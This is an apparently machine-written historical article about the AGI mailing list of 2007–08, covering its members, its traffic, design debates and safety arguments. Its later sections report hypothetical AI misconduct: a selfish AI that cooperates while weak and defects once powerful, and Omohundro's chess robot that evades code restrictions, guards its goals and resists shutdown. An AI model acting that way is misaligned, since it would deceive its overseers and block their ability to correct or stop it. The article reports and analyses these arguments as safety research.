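# The AGI mailing list in 2007 and 2008: its debates on design, safety and timing

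## The list, its members and its traffic

The AGI list was a public email list about artificial general intelligence (AGI), software that can learn and solve problems across domains, as people can. The Artificial General Intelligence Research Institute (AGIRI), a non-profit, sponsored it. Messages survive from 2002 onward. In 2007 and 2008, around the time of the first AGI conference, members argued daily about how to build a general intelligence, whether it would be safe and how soon it would come.

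Bruce Klein directed AGIRI, according to the notes to a talk by Goertzel (2007), and was also president of Novamente, the company where Ben Goertzel was developing an AGI design of the same name. The list was still open to criticism of the company's approach. Richard Loosemore, one of its most persistent writers, thought that designs of that general kind would fail.

### AGI and narrow AI

When Nason (2007) asked for definitions in *Ben Goertzel*, Goertzel contrasted AGI with "narrow AI", programs that solve particular, highly specialised types of problems. IBM's chess computer Deep Blue is narrow in this sense. An AGI would have to cope with new kinds of problem without a programmer first specifying each one.

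Taking part in the list did not require believing in a machine that can do everything. *Artificial General Intelligence* (Wang, 2007), an online introduction to the field, repeats the wording that Pei Wang and Goertzel had settled on, that an AGI has "the potential to solve any problem in any domain, given proper experience". An unsigned list message that the mathematician Marcus Hutter kept in his *AGI Mail-archiv (excerpt on AIXI)* goes further. Its writer defines intelligence as the ability to achieve complex goals in complex environments, then points out that any system with finite computing resources will be better at some of those goals than at others. On that view generality is a matter of degree, and people are not fully general either. Goertzel disliked the rival phrase "human-level AI" because he thought it set the goal too low.

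The name "Artificial General Intelligence" was chosen partly for diplomacy. Goertzel had wanted to call a book of papers "Real AI", but others found that too confrontational, and Shane Legg, who later co-founded DeepMind, suggested the alternative. Goertzel and Cassio Pennachin began compiling the book in 2001, and it came out in 2006. The subject was still marginal then. Goertzel estimated that at least 50 of the 2,000 people at a mainstream AI conference were interested in talking about it, and he considered that progress.

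On the list in 2008, the term "AGI" covered logic engines, cognitive architectures (designs for a whole mind, with memory, perception and planning as parts), simulated brains and many private schemes. Wang complains that many people now equate AGI with large language models.

### How the list worked

Members sent messages to one address, and software forwarded each message, including replies, to every subscriber. Subscribers could not vote a message down or edit one they had sent, and anyone who wanted to avoid a tiresome correspondent had to skip that person's posts themselves.

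People usually copied the message they were answering into their reply and marked the copied lines with an angle bracket. A copy of a copy got two brackets. In a post of 14 July, for example, Ed Porter answers Abram Demski point by point, and below his answer are seven older messages, each quoted inside the next, followed by a series of identical list footers (Porter, 2008). Four of the messages were sent on the same Monday morning, at 8:58, 9:19, 10:40 and 10:59. Those gaps left little time for a moderator to read each message before releasing it, so moderation, if there was any, was probably light.

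The Mail Archive, a public website that stores email lists, kept copies of the list's messages and numbered them in order. It replaced email addresses with a placeholder, and many of its pages lack a sender or a date, so readers often have to identify a message's author from a signature or from a header quoted in someone else's message. Because the messages are numbered in order, a few datable ones are enough to estimate the traffic.

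| Period | Archive numbers | Messages | Days | Messages per day |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| January 2003 to about 19 October 2007 | 456 to 7972 | 7,516 | about 1,740 | 4.3 |
| About 19 October 2007 to 24 April 2008 | 7972 to 11011 | 3,039 | 188 | 16.2 |
| 24 April to about 14 July 2008 | 11011 to 12420 | 1,409 | 81 | 17.4 |

The rate then rose slowly to 18 or 19 a day by early September, judging by the number on Mahoney's (2008) reply to a message of 5 September. At five minutes a message, reading everything in the spring of 2008 would have taken well over an hour a day.

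These figures count only the messages the archive kept. The first row is an average over nearly five years, so it does not show when traffic rose. The list may have become busier some months before October 2007, in which case the earlier years averaged fewer than four messages a day. At the first row's average rate, the 456 messages before January 2003 would have taken about three and a half months, which would mean the archive began in the autumn of 2002. This is a guess, since a new list may attract a burst of mail.

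Whether traffic fell after 2008 is harder to establish because the list later moved to another host, Topicbox, where its archive is numbered separately. The list was still in use in 2024, when Grossberg (2024) replied to a message of 27 October, defending his neural-network theory against the charge that it shared the faults of deep learning.

### The main writers

Goertzel was involved in almost everything around the list. According to UMBC ebiquity's *Ben Goertzel*, a biography from about 2008, he was running Novamente, which made intelligent characters for online games and virtual worlds, and starting OpenCog, an open-source AGI framework that grew out of the Novamente design. He was also Director of Research at the Singularity Institute for Artificial Intelligence, where Eliezer Yudkowsky, a prominent writer on the dangers of advanced AI, was a research fellow.

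Pei Wang, of Temple University, designed NARS, the Non-Axiomatic Reasoning System, to reason with too little knowledge and too few resources. Loosemore came from cognitive science and had been at Bangor and Warwick alongside the reasoning researcher Mike Oaksford. On the list he kept returning to the complex systems problem, the argument that ordinary engineering will fail to build a mind if minds are complex systems in his sense.

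Matt Mahoney worked on data compression and liked to argue from the literature. The September 2008 message ends with a numbered bibliography of eighteen works, including works by Turing and Shannon. Mark Waser argued about machine ethics as well as design. Porter wrote long posts on how brains and reasoning programs link pieces of knowledge. J. Storrs Hall, of the Institute for Molecular Manufacturing, published *Beyond AI*, a book on giving machines a conscience, in 2007. Demski later went into AI alignment research, the effort to make AI systems pursue what people intend.

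A larger and more varied group also posted to the list. Richfield (2008), replying to a message Mahoney had sent on 17 April, proposed that religious people should welcome AI and life-extension research as "a sort of atom-smasher for understanding reality". He thought that if the machines worked, we would learn something about God, and if they failed for reasons we understood, the point of failure would be where God came in.

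### AGI-08

Some of these people had already met in person at a workshop in May 2006, which Klein helped Goertzel to organise. Wang put the attendance at about 40 researchers. Goertzel called it probably the first large-scale collision between academic AI researchers and "radical futurists", who included Yudkowsky and the artificial-brain researcher Hugo de Garis. He was struck by how small the gap between the two groups was, and thought many of the academics were privately more interested in superhuman AI than they liked to admit at work.

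The first full conference, AGI-08, took place at the University of Memphis from 1 to 3 March 2008. Wang, Goertzel and Stan Franklin, a computer scientist at Memphis, edited the proceedings. The organisers' page of papers, AGI-08 (2008), gives the number accepted as 49 but lists 50. The computer-science bibliography DBLP, in *AGI 2008* (2008), lists 32 full papers, nine position statements and eight workshop papers in the printed volume, a total of 49. The extra paper on the organisers' page seems to be a workshop paper by Natasha Vita-More, which DBLP omits.

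Established academics took part, including John Laird, who spoke on Soar, and John Pollock, who spoke on OSCAR. Both systems were long-running attempts at a complete reasoning agent. The programme of AGI-08 (2008) gave more time to cognitive architectures, language and logic than to learning, though learning had its own session, with a panel that Hall chaired. Another panel session was titled "Catalyzing the Coming AGI Renaissance".

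A workshop after the conference covered social implications. De Garis contributed *The Artilect War*, on whether humanity should build godlike machines, and Bill Hibbard argued for open-source AI. The workshop papers also included Steve Omohundro's *The Basic AI Drives*, which list members argued over.

Some of the list's leading members also wrote papers for the 2008 conference. Goertzel was an author of five of the 49 papers, Hall of two and Wang of one. The organisers of the following year's meeting posted their call for papers to the list, and AGI-09's *Second Conference on Artificial General Intelligence* names Hall again, along with Jürgen Schmidhuber and Moshe Looks of Google. Loosemore, Mahoney, Waser, Porter and Demski have no paper in the 2008 volume, but on the list they could get same-day answers to their objections from researchers who did.

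### SL4 and Loosemore's dispute there

The AGI list also shared members with SL4, an older email list on superhuman AI and its risks, where Yudkowsky was a leading voice. In May 2002, Goertzel wrote a questionnaire for comparing AGI designs, *Questions about any Would-Be AGI System* (Goertzel, 2002), which was attached to an SL4 message. He conceded that it leaned towards his own design and asked for comments. Some discussions ran on both lists, and the economist Robin Hanson asked the same question on each.

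Loosemore came to the AGI list's 2007 and 2008 debates with a history from SL4. That history began after Yudkowsky posted part of a book chapter on the conjunction fallacy. The chapter uses a well-known experiment about a woman called Linda, who is outspoken and was deeply concerned with social justice as a student. Many people judge it more probable that Linda is a bank teller and an active feminist than that she is a bank teller, which cannot be right, since every feminist bank teller is a bank teller.

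Loosemore (2006) objected in May of that year in *The Conjunction Fallacy Fallacy*, and by August the exchange had turned bitter. He argued that in ordinary talk people may well hear the second option as "a bank teller and not a feminist". More broadly, he claimed that the mental shortcuts behind such answers might be parts of a powerful, adaptive way of thinking that is not based on logic, and that psychologists tended to dismiss them as mistakes. On 25 August Yudkowsky (2006) replied that experimenters had ruled out the first idea long ago, and that the field already treats these shortcuts as useful methods, which the mistakes help to reveal. He called Loosemore ignorant of the literature and told him to read it.

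Loosemore and Yudkowsky agreed more than their tone suggests, since both thought the shortcuts often serve people well. They disagreed about what the research literature said and whether Loosemore knew it. Yudkowsky did little to check the second point. Loosemore had named eleven researchers, most of them as sharing his view, and Yudkowsky reported looking up two, Oaksford and Phil Johnson-Laird. Loosemore had mentioned Johnson-Laird only as someone whose work he had criticised. Yudkowsky did not get to Tetlock and Mellers, who do study judgement. Still, Loosemore had tried one of the standard experiments on himself and offered his own wrong answer as evidence against the usual interpretation. Yudkowsky pointed out that the usual interpretation predicts exactly that answer.

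The next evening Loosemore reposted his old contributions to SL4 in a numbered series. Part 2 of *Loosemore's Collected Writings on SL4* (Loosemore, 2006) contains an early version of the complex systems argument and a complaint about people who were "unbelievably scornful" of the research behind it. He sent part 9 less than four minutes after part 2.

Yudkowsky then banned Loosemore from SL4. Loosemore later described the Singularity Institute's circle as cult-like and intolerant of dissent, and said he was banned for proposing that an outside expert settle the dispute. Luke Muehlhauser of the Singularity Institute said in 2012 that Loosemore was banned for dishonesty in his messages, which Loosemore denied. The ban left the AGI list more open than SL4 to his argument about complex systems, and he pressed it there.

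### Complaints about quality

Discussions on the AGI list could turn personal, as one did in July 2008. It concerned forward and backward chaining, two ways for a program to use if-then rules. Forward chaining starts from known facts and works out what follows, while backward chaining starts from a possible conclusion and looks for facts that would support it. Porter had suggested that the difference might be arbitrary without some reference to time. Loosemore called this incorrect, but attributed the words to Jim Bromer, who had been quoting Porter. Porter thought the criticism unfair, and Waser told him to read Loosemore more charitably. Porter replied that he generally skipped Waser's posts because they seemed more concerned with ego than with truth.

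Demski then sent a short example in which an alarm sounds if and only if there is a fire. A forward chainer that learns of a fire concludes that the alarm is sounding, and one that learns the alarm is sounding concludes that there is a fire. A backward chainer checks for a fire to find out whether the alarm is sounding, or checks the alarm to find out whether there is a fire. The two procedures differ even though the rule works in both directions and doesn't mention time. Demski thought Waser was right but had given little justification. Porter restated the point and politely asked whether this was the accepted definition.

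Outsiders could be harsher about the list. A reader of *Overcoming Bias*, a blog where Hanson and Yudkowsky both wrote, read a remark there that most people who want to build AGI are utterly unsuited to the task, and at first found it arrogant. Then the reader opened the AGI list's archive. In one thread, someone suggested that many of our neurons die around age 12 because of faulty "dimensional tagging". The reader was appalled, above all because Goertzel kept answering such posts.

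One thread is a small sample, and Goertzel's habit of answering nearly anyone was sometimes useful. In August 2008 someone on the list asked whether an AGI would need to be able to play, and he wrote an essay on the logic of play in response.

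## Can a general intelligence be designed part by part?

Most AGI designs of 2007 and 2008 specified a mind's parts in advance: its format for storing knowledge, its rules for reasoning and its procedures for learning. Loosemore argued that this method would probably fail however good the parts were. He mainly criticized designs that attached explicit numbers to beliefs, such as Novamente and NARS.

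### Novamente, NARS and the statistical alternative

Both designs stored knowledge as statements, each with a truth value to show how strongly the system held it. Temple University's *NARS as an AGI*, an outline of Wang's theory, derives these values from counts of evidence. For the statement "ravens are black", a black raven is positive evidence, a raven of any other colour is negative evidence, and things that aren't ravens don't count. If w⁺ is the amount of positive evidence and w is the total, then

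frequency f = w⁺ / w

confidence c = w / (w + k)

where k is a constant that sets how much future evidence to allow for. Take k = 1. A system that has met nine black ravens and one white one has a frequency of 0.9 and a confidence of 10/11, or about 0.91. After ninety black ravens and ten white ones the frequency is still 0.9, but the confidence is 0.99. The two numbers also put limits on the near future. In the first case, the next raven must move the frequency to either 9/11 or 10/11. Neither number measures whether ravens really are black. Wang assumed that a system never has the knowledge or the time to establish that, so its truth values can only summarise its experience.

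*Probabilistic Logic Networks* (Goertzel, Iklé and colleagues, 2008) described the reasoning component of Novamente. This component also used two numbers, a probability and a measure of confidence in that probability. Goertzel's group relied on a theorem of Richard Cox, which shows that any measure of plausibility meeting a few common-sense conditions is ordinary probability on another scale. Wang did not accept probability as the foundation, but the group borrowed from his work where the probability mathematics became impractical. Goertzel's group wanted the system to reason from billions of premises, and acknowledged that practical use was at an early stage.

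Novamente's other learning methods worked on the same store of knowledge. In a list message signed Ben, the writer, evidently Goertzel, recalled that the team first wanted an architecture that could take any number of AI algorithms. They ended up with a few, all based on probability, and tuned the rest of the system heavily to fit them, so its parts were already less separable than the designers had hoped.

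Mahoney thought people should stop trying to write a system's knowledge, or even to read it. He cited Cyc, a long-running project whose staff entered common-sense facts by hand, as an example of the wrong approach. James Ratcliff, another list member, wanted to be able to look inside an AGI and correct its mistakes. Mahoney replied that the contents would total about 10⁹ bits and that nobody could comprehend them. He argued that any model simple enough to debug was too simple to scale up. He proposed choosing a scored test, a theory of learning and a body of training data, then adjusting the learner until the score improved.

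He illustrated this with the analogy questions in the SAT, the American college entrance test. A program built a table of word associations from 50 million words of news articles, then compressed it with singular value decomposition, a standard way of reducing a large table to its main patterns. After that, nobody could point to the entry that linked "cat" to "dog". A reader commenting on the novelist Ken MacLeod's blog, *The Early Days of a Better Nation* (MacLeod, 2008), reported that a statistical program of this kind had reached human level on such questions. Mahoney thought statistical methods could do in minutes or hours what had taken Cyc decades. Ratcliff objected that the method suited narrow tasks that were easy to score, such as recognising characters, and that nobody could assemble thousands of examples of every piece of common sense.

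After reading Novamente's detailed design in November 2007, Waser believed that someone could build an AGI on top of it, but he did not believe it was the quickest route. He rated it very highly as a system for discovering patterns in large quantities of data. He also found gaps that he thought the design had no realistic way to fill, including reasoning by analogy. He thought the team should already have built ways to keep knowledge usable at any scale and to divide it into modules without cutting useful connections between them. He suspected that the design was more complicated than an AGI needed, just as a bird's biology is more complicated than flight requires.

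Loosemore said this summed up his feelings pretty well. But he thought the gaps had a common cause, and that assigning a doctoral student to each would not close them.

### The complex systems problem

Loosemore called that cause the complex systems problem. He had been making this argument on SL4 since at least September 2005, when he complained in *The Relevance of Complex Systems* that an opponent had confused it with chaos theory. He meant systems whose overall behaviour is orderly but which nobody can work out from the rules their parts follow, and he had no interest in chaotic systems.

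Loosemore's standard example was the Game of Life, devised by the mathematician John Conway. It runs on a grid of cells, each alive or dead. A live cell survives to the next step if two or three of its eight neighbours are alive, and a dead cell comes alive if exactly three are. These rules produce stable blocks, shapes that crawl across the grid and "guns" that fire a stream of such shapes. Loosemore claimed that no set of equations would ever produce a description of all the regular forms from the rules.

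In October 2007 a list member called Josh, probably J. Storrs Hall, objected that one can explain the patterns by running many simulations and looking for them. Loosemore replied with his central argument, which imagines Conway starting with a list of patterns and looking for rules that would produce them. He could learn from simulation what any given rules do, but not which rules to try. Newton, by contrast, could work back from elliptical orbits to the inverse-square law because a compact mathematical relationship connects the two. If minds are complex systems, an AGI designer who starts from intelligent behaviour and looks for mechanisms has the same problem as this imaginary Conway.

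Loosemore thought they very probably were. On his blog in April 2008 he listed four features that make a system's overall behaviour intractable when its components have them:

- memory: a component uses stored information about its past when it settles what to do next
- development: a component changes its character over time
- identity: the result of an interaction depends on which individuals take part, and not only on their types
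- nonlinearity: the functions describing the behaviour are deeply nonlinear, so effects are not simply proportional to causes

A mind that learns its own concepts from experience seems to need all four features. Loosemore conceded elsewhere that no fixed list of features always produces complexity. He relied on a pattern across the systems people had studied and offered no proof.

People reason, more or less, with degrees of belief, so designers choose mechanisms for the parts that also use degrees of belief. Loosemore saw no justification for this. In the complex systems he knew of, the whole did not resemble the parts, and a system that followed the rules of probability at both levels would be very unusual. He thought a design with such parts might work well for a while on knowledge that a programmer had set up, then gradually stop working as it learned for itself. He compared it to laying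 flat tiles on a gently curved surface, where each tile seems to fit its neighbours until the area gets large.

Loosemore thought this problem was separate from computational complexity, where computations grow too fast as problems get bigger. Mike Tintner, another member, had taken them to be the same. An algorithm that needed a computer the size of a galaxy would suffer from computational complexity, but nothing would be wrong with the algorithm itself. An algorithm with the problem Loosemore described would never reach human-level intelligence on any computer, and might get worse as it grew.

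### The concept-builders

In July 2008, replying to John G. Rose, Loosemore gave a hypothetical example in which evolution built minds out of "concept-builder" units that all compete with one another. Most are inactive at any moment. Some produce new units, and some focus persistently on what a small cluster of others is doing.

An observer would still see a good deal of order. One unit appears to represent "chair" and another "desperation", and a new unit looks like a combination of two existing concepts. But in Loosemore's example the balance of the fighting between units makes the system intelligent. Because of the apparent order, an engineer might treat the fighting as waste and build a tidy version with a precise meaning for every unit. Loosemore added that a system could be 99% understandable and still depend on the incomprehensible 1%.

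The engineer also could not build the 99% first and work out the rest later. Knowing what the missing mechanisms must do would not help the engineer work out what they look like, so the engineer would have to try every possible mechanism in turn. There might not even be a mechanism that could make the tidy version work.

Loosemore thought this left a designer with three choices:

1. Build the tidy version and hope. If minds are like the example, this never works.
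2. Build the tidy version and search for what it lacks. This could conceivably work, but might need a planet-sized computer and as long as evolution took.
3. Stay as close as possible to the human cognitive system, which evolution has already tested, and close the remaining gap by adjusting parameters.

He said many AI researchers had taken the first course and Goertzel was among the more enlightened ones taking the second. The third was his own. His 2006 workshop paper proposed a more experimental kind of AI research, which he called "theoretical psychology", to find out how candidate mechanisms affect overall performance. He had earlier wanted software that would let a researcher compare 100 cognitive designs in a week. Michael Wilson replied on SL4 that nobody could specify designs that fast unless they were very simple or very similar.

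Rose was not convinced that closeness to the human brain would be enough, and pointed out that a monkey's brain is close. Loosemore's own example assumes that the crucial 1% is the part that seems to serve no purpose. Cognitive psychologists also study the mind from outside, so someone copying the mind from their findings could leave that part out as easily as the engineer did. Copying every cell would avoid this, but Loosemore was proposing to copy the cognitive system, which is a much looser description of what to copy.

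He presented all this as an argument about risk. He thought the risk that minds are complex systems was high enough to assume the worst, though he did not claim that they definitely are, or that AGI is impossible. Yet he also held that nobody could ever measure the risk, which makes it hard to see how he knew it was high. For support he pointed to fifty years of disappointment in AI, which he would expect if he was right, but a shortage of computing power and data would have led to much the same record.

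### Objections and replies

Loosemore asked Wang to suppose that human concepts interact through numbers that mean nothing to us, and that this is because no cleaner system can be fully intelligent. For example, a person asked whether all ravens are black might normally say yes, but might start thinking of mutants and spilled paint if the questioner is a psychologist. The answer then depends less on the stored numbers about ravens than on who is asking. Wang agreed that no tractable theory of probability would capture such a mechanism, but replied that he was not trying to duplicate the human mind and that numerical truth values were a necessary but very small part of an AGI. He also thought that messy concepts might follow a logic at a deeper level, though one very different from mathematical logic. Wang's reply makes NARS less dependent on its numbers than Loosemore implied, but it gives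 no reason to think that a cleaner system could be fully intelligent.

Goertzel accepted more of the premises in his December 2007 reply. He agreed that an AGI would contain a lot of complexity and that people could not set all its parameters from outside, so the system would have to tune itself. But if one component tunes another, something must tune the tuner. Goertzel proposed that a component could be tuned by one slightly less complex than itself, so that the demands shrink at each step. He admitted that he had not defined complexity formally and that Novamente did not literally contain such a chain, though he thought it relied on the same logic. He also said that Loosemore's case rested on intuition as much as his own did.

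Loosemore's reply, which Ratcliff quoted in his own message, described two imaginary systems. One stores an explicit truth value with each statement, such as 0.9 for "I like cats", and the machinery for maintaining these values breaks down as the system grows. The other stores no truth values. Its symbols carry numbers that have no interpretation, and an outside operation computes a truth value from a group of connected symbols. If only the second design works, tuning the first would not produce it, because adjusting a parameter changes a number without changing the architecture.

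Ratcliff answered that both systems would need some kind of tuning, because both would have to update themselves on learning, say, that the speaker dislikes a particular cat. That is true, but it doesn't explain how tuning would fix a bad architecture. Loosemore had only supposed that Goertzel's truth values would fail, and Goertzel could have disputed that.

Porter made a practical objection in the same month. If early designs contained mistakes, he argued, people would revise the software, as they do with any complicated new system. He added that waiting until someone had reverse-engineered the brain would be risky, because less scrupulous groups might build an AGI first. Loosemore had not asked anyone to wait for a complete account of the brain, but Porter was right that builders can recover from a wrong first design if they are willing to abandon it.

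Porter returned to the subject on 23 April 2008, after reading the blog post about the four features. He was sure that AI systems with all four had worked roughly as planned, though he couldn't name one offhand. Loosemore replied that he had never denied that narrow AI could work, but he claimed that nobody could extend such systems into an AGI. He said their builders had been "mollycoddling" them by keeping them out of general environments, running them only for short periods, and not letting them work out the meanings of their own symbols.

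Porter then gave the example of the network of computers that runs Google, which had stored and adapted to enormous amounts of information for about a decade and remained stable. He rightly pointed out that the blog post's claim covered natural and engineered systems in general, with no exception for narrow ones. And if the trouble begins only in something as large as an AGI, Loosemore needed to estimate how large, which he could not do. Google's engineers did, however, choose what their system's data meant and watch over its operation, so it was sheltered in the way Loosemore described. The example therefore refutes the blog post's claim as written but not his narrower one.

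Demski read the workshop paper more sympathetically on his blog in March 2008. He distinguished unprovable mathematical facts from results that one can get only by running the computation, and thought the second kind mattered for AI. A planning program has to search through possible plans, and its programmers would not need it if they could predict the answer from its rules. On this reading, unpredictability is a normal consequence of building AI logically and no reason to stop. A commenter added that programmers cannot prove most large programs correct either, but still write working ones. Demski conceded to Loosemore that an AGI might need a messier, experimental approach, because hard problems require approximations, which rarely follow from the statement of the problem.

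Loosemore thanked him but said he had missed the point, since the argument was about tangled low-level mechanisms, not the difficulty of planning. He predicted that researchers who ignored it would make no real progress and never find clear evidence of their mistake, because they could always tell themselves that the problem was harder than they had thought. This made it nearly impossible to test the argument by looking at whether their projects failed. Loosemore was still citing the paper years later, together with a *Complex Cognitive Systems Manifesto* from 2011.

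### An assessment against today's neural networks

The recent success of large neural networks is a better test of Loosemore's view. These networks are built from simple units with nonlinear responses, and their developers do not specify what each unit represents. In hindsight, Loosemore was largely right about the internal structure of a working system, but wrong about how people would have to find one.

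A language model doesn't store an explicit truth value, such as 0.9, for "I like cats". Researchers can, however, train a simple classifier on a model's internal activity to estimate whether it represents a statement as true. This resembles the second of Loosemore's imaginary systems, in which an outside operation computes truth. The success of language models also supports Mahoney's position, because text that people wrote for other purposes supplied the examples of common sense that Ratcliff thought nobody could assemble.

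The opacity is partial. Jack Lindsey and colleagues at Anthropic (2025), in *On the Biology of a Large Language Model*, traced how Claude 3.5 Haiku added 36 and 59. One pathway estimated the rough size of the sum while another worked out the last digit. When they asked the model for its method, its answer described the schoolbook procedure of carrying the one. Their technique gave them satisfying insight into about a quarter of the prompts they tried. A programmer would not have designed addition that way, which supports Loosemore's view. But he had expected that the crucial mechanisms would never make sense, even once someone had found them, and this one does.

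Loosemore's third choice, staying close to human cognition, fares worse, because developers did not get these systems that way. The models did learn from human writing, which is a product of the human mind, but Loosemore wanted to copy the mind's mechanisms. A stronger point in his favour is that developers settle many design questions by building variants and measuring them, much as he recommended.

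The weak point in his argument was the assumption that a search for unknown mechanisms must be blind. Training a neural network is such a search, but a guided one. For each of the network's adjustable numbers, the training algorithm calculates whether a small increase would raise or lower the error, then changes the number in the direction that lowers it. Nobody has to know what the finished mechanism will look like. The Game of Life was a misleading example because its rules are all-or-nothing, so no such calculation can show which way to change them.

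*Over the Edge of Chaos* (Susnjak, McIntosh and colleagues, 2024) raised the worry about scale again. It proposed that systems built on the transformer, the network design behind most language models, might reach a critical level of complexity and then stop improving or become unstable. Models have improved greatly since, so any such threshold must be above the level of the 2024 models. Loosemore's prediction about a system left to itself for a lifetime has been tested less. Developers usually fix a model's internal numbers before release, so most of its development happens under their supervision, which he could still call mollycoddling.

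Training a neural network resembles Goertzel's self-tuning in that something simpler adjusts something more complex. But Goertzel proposed a chain of tuners, each slightly simpler than what it tuned, whereas a single short training algorithm can set billions of numbers. He also had in mind a running system whose components adjust one another, while a training algorithm adjusts the network from outside, and people choose the architecture, the data and the measure of error. Loosemore's objection about truth values therefore still partly applies, because ordinary training does not redesign an architecture either. It matters less for neural networks because their architecture specifies so little about what a concept or a belief is, and that can be learned in training. The designs of Novamente and NARS fixed those answers in advance, and tuning the numbers would not have changed them if they were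 wrong.

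## Would a general intelligence be safe, and what would make it so?

Loosemore distrusted explicit goals for much the same reason he distrusted explicit truth values. In March 2008 he argued with Waser about whether advanced AIs would behave as Omohundro's AGI-08 paper predicted. By then people on the list had been discussing safety for years, largely in Yudkowsky's terms.

### Friendliness and the demand for proof

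Yudkowsky used "Friendliness" to mean that an AI's goals are good for humanity and remain so. Goertzel and Pitt (2012) pointed out in *Nine Ways to Bias Open-Source AGI Toward Friendliness* that nobody had specified exactly what that required. In 2004 Yudkowsky proposed, roughly, extrapolating the values that all people share when they are at their best. Goertzel suggested the values of joy, growth and freedom.

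An AI that can rewrite its own code might also damage its goals by accident. Yudkowsky therefore wanted a mathematical proof, or a verbal argument nearly as rigorous, that its goals would survive the rewriting. Wilson, who had argued with Loosemore on SL4, defended this demand on another AGIRI list. If a method only makes Friendliness probable, he said, any flaw that the AI does not quickly correct is likely to move its goals away from what people want. If each rewrite has a 99.9% chance of leaving the goals intact, independently of the others, the chance that they survive 1,000 rewrites is 0.999¹⁰⁰⁰, or about 37%. Wilson knew of ways to reduce the risk, but preferred a proof if one was available.

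Yudkowsky also thought that testing could miss the problem. In a message to Goertzel on the AGI list, he imagined a programmer who believes that morality rests on rational self-interest and so builds a completely selfish AI. While the AI is weak, it benefits from cooperating with the programmer, who sees exactly the good behaviour the theory predicts. Once the AI is much more capable than people, it no longer benefits from cooperating. Yudkowsky admitted that his confidence in such outcomes rested on a theory he had not written down. In 2003 he called his published account of Friendliness "confessedly incomplete" and agreed that this was alarming.

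Goertzel and Pitt doubted that anyone could supply the proof. A proof would probably need large advances in several branches of mathematics and a formal definition of Friendliness. It might also need a formal description of the physical world, and physics has no complete theory to base one on. These are good reasons not to expect a proof soon, but they don't make an unproved system safer.

### Hibbard's proposal and the smiling faces

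Hibbard (2003) attacked the Singularity Institute's approach in *Critique of the SIAI Guidelines on Friendly AI*, which he posted to both the AGI list and SL4 on 9 May. He complained that the guidelines left words such as "good" and "mistaken" undefined. He argued that wealthy organisations would own the most powerful machines and could define the words to suit themselves, so he wanted government regulation. Yudkowsky replied the next day that few people want to destroy the world on purpose. He feared that someone would get the definitions wrong and build an AI that did not do what its builder expected.

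Hibbard had published an alternative in 2001. Engineers would first train simple machines to recognise happiness in people's faces, voices and body language. They would then build what these machines had learned into more intelligent machines as basic values, so that human happiness rewarded the intelligent machines and unhappiness punished them. Durant Schoon, another list member, warned that "bliss-bots" might invade people and keep them happy with chemicals. Hibbard answered that drugs give only short-term happiness, and that an intelligent AI would learn this.

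The argument resumed in June 2006, again on both lists, after Yudkowsky used Hibbard's proposal as a cautionary example in a draft book chapter. He suggested that an AI built that way might fill the galaxy with microscopic pictures of smiling faces. He compared it to a US Army neural network that supposedly learned to tell cloudy days from sunny ones instead of detecting tanks, as its trainers wanted. His argument does not depend on the tank story, which may be a legend.

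That argument depends on the difference between telling two things apart and classifying them. Any competent AI can tell a microscopic smiley from a smiling person, but Yudkowsky asked which of them it would count as happiness. In his example, the training data has three smiles marked positive and twelve dogs, cats, boats and cars marked negative. The rules "a smiling person" and "anything shaped like a smile" both fit this data perfectly. The data includes no microscopic smileys because the young AI had no power to make them. A larger neural network given the same examples could still learn the wrong rule.

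Hibbard thought it inconsistent to imagine a system clever enough to rule the galaxy but too stupid to recognise a human. He argued that people largely agree about what a human is, so an AI rewarded for agreeing with them would learn to classify things as they do. By 2004 he had also revised his plan so that one set of processes would keep learning to recognise people and their happiness, rewarded by people's agreement, and another would learn how to act on the result. Yudkowsky replied that this AI could fill the galaxy with tiny speakers chirping "Yes! Good job!"

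Hibbard was right that a capable system can learn what people mean, but it can still pursue the signal that its training rewarded. Yudkowsky had shown that the proposal allowed a disastrous outcome, but not how likely that outcome was. Hibbard did not believe anyone could prove that an AI would stay friendly forever, and thought that making this "more likely" was about the best anyone could do.

### Omohundro's chess robot

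Hibbard and Yudkowsky were arguing about values that concern people, but Omohundro argued that an AI could be dangerous even if its goal had nothing to do with people. His example, in his ten-minute *AGI-08 Talk* (Omohundro, 2009), given on 3 March 2008, was a chess-playing robot. He assumed only that an intelligent system, whether built from neural networks, theorem provers or anything else, takes the actions most likely to accomplish its goal.

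Such a robot has a strong reason to improve itself, because a better learning algorithm helps in every later game. Its builders might try to prevent this by denying it access to its own code, but it would look for a way around the restriction. It could build a second agent to do the forbidden computations, or add a new layer of software and modify that.

Before changing itself, the robot would need to know what it was trying to achieve. If it also plays draughts, for example, it has to decide how much a win at each game is worth. Omohundro used the economists' notion of a utility function, which gives every outcome a number for its desirability. A system without consistent preferences can waste its resources. One that prefers Memphis to New York, New York to Chicago and Chicago to Memphis will keep paying to travel in a circle. According to the expected utility theorem, a system avoids this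 kind of loss only if it behaves as though it chose the action *a* with the highest value of

EU(a) = Σ P(outcome | a) × U(outcome)

where P is the probability it assigns to an outcome and U is its utility function.

It would then protect that function. A robot altered to prefer something else would win fewer games, so by its present standard the alteration is a bad one. Omohundro allowed three exceptions:

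- a utility function that refers to its own stored value
- one that takes up so much memory that deleting unused parts is worthwhile
- a deliberate change that makes a threat of retaliation believable

He also warned against defining success as a high number in the robot's internal win counter, because the robot could increase the number without playing.

By the same reasoning, the robot would protect itself. Suppose it expects to win 1,000 more games if it stays on, and has a 10% chance of stopping an operator who wants to turn it off. Resisting is then worth 100 expected wins, while giving in is worth none. More space, time, energy and matter would also help with almost any goal, and the robot has no built-in reason to care whom it hurts to get them. Omohundro compared the result to "a human sociopath obsessed with playing chess".

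The theorem requires preferences to be consistent but does not restrict their content. A robot could consistently prefer to stop when its operator asks, or care only about the current game, and the calculation about 1,000 future wins would not apply. *The basic AI drives* (Omohundro, 2008) allows for this, since it describes the drives as tendencies that will be present "unless explicitly counteracted". Omohundro therefore gave a good reason to expect trouble from a carelessly specified goal, but did not show that careful designers would fail. He ended the talk by asking designers to include human values.

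### Goal stacks and motivational-emotional systems

Loosemore thought that Omohundro had assumed, without saying so, that the system would be controlled by a goal stack. Its goals would be explicit statements in its own language, which it would break down into subgoals and actions. Loosemore's alternative was a motivational-emotional system (MES), in which many diffuse urges and constraints steer behaviour together. He had proposed something like it on SL4 in 2005.

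If the top goal in the chess robot's stack is "win as many games as possible", when the operator reaches for the switch the robot derives the subgoal "keep running" and then "keep the operator away from the switch". It has no reason to reject this plan unless a programmer has added another goal.

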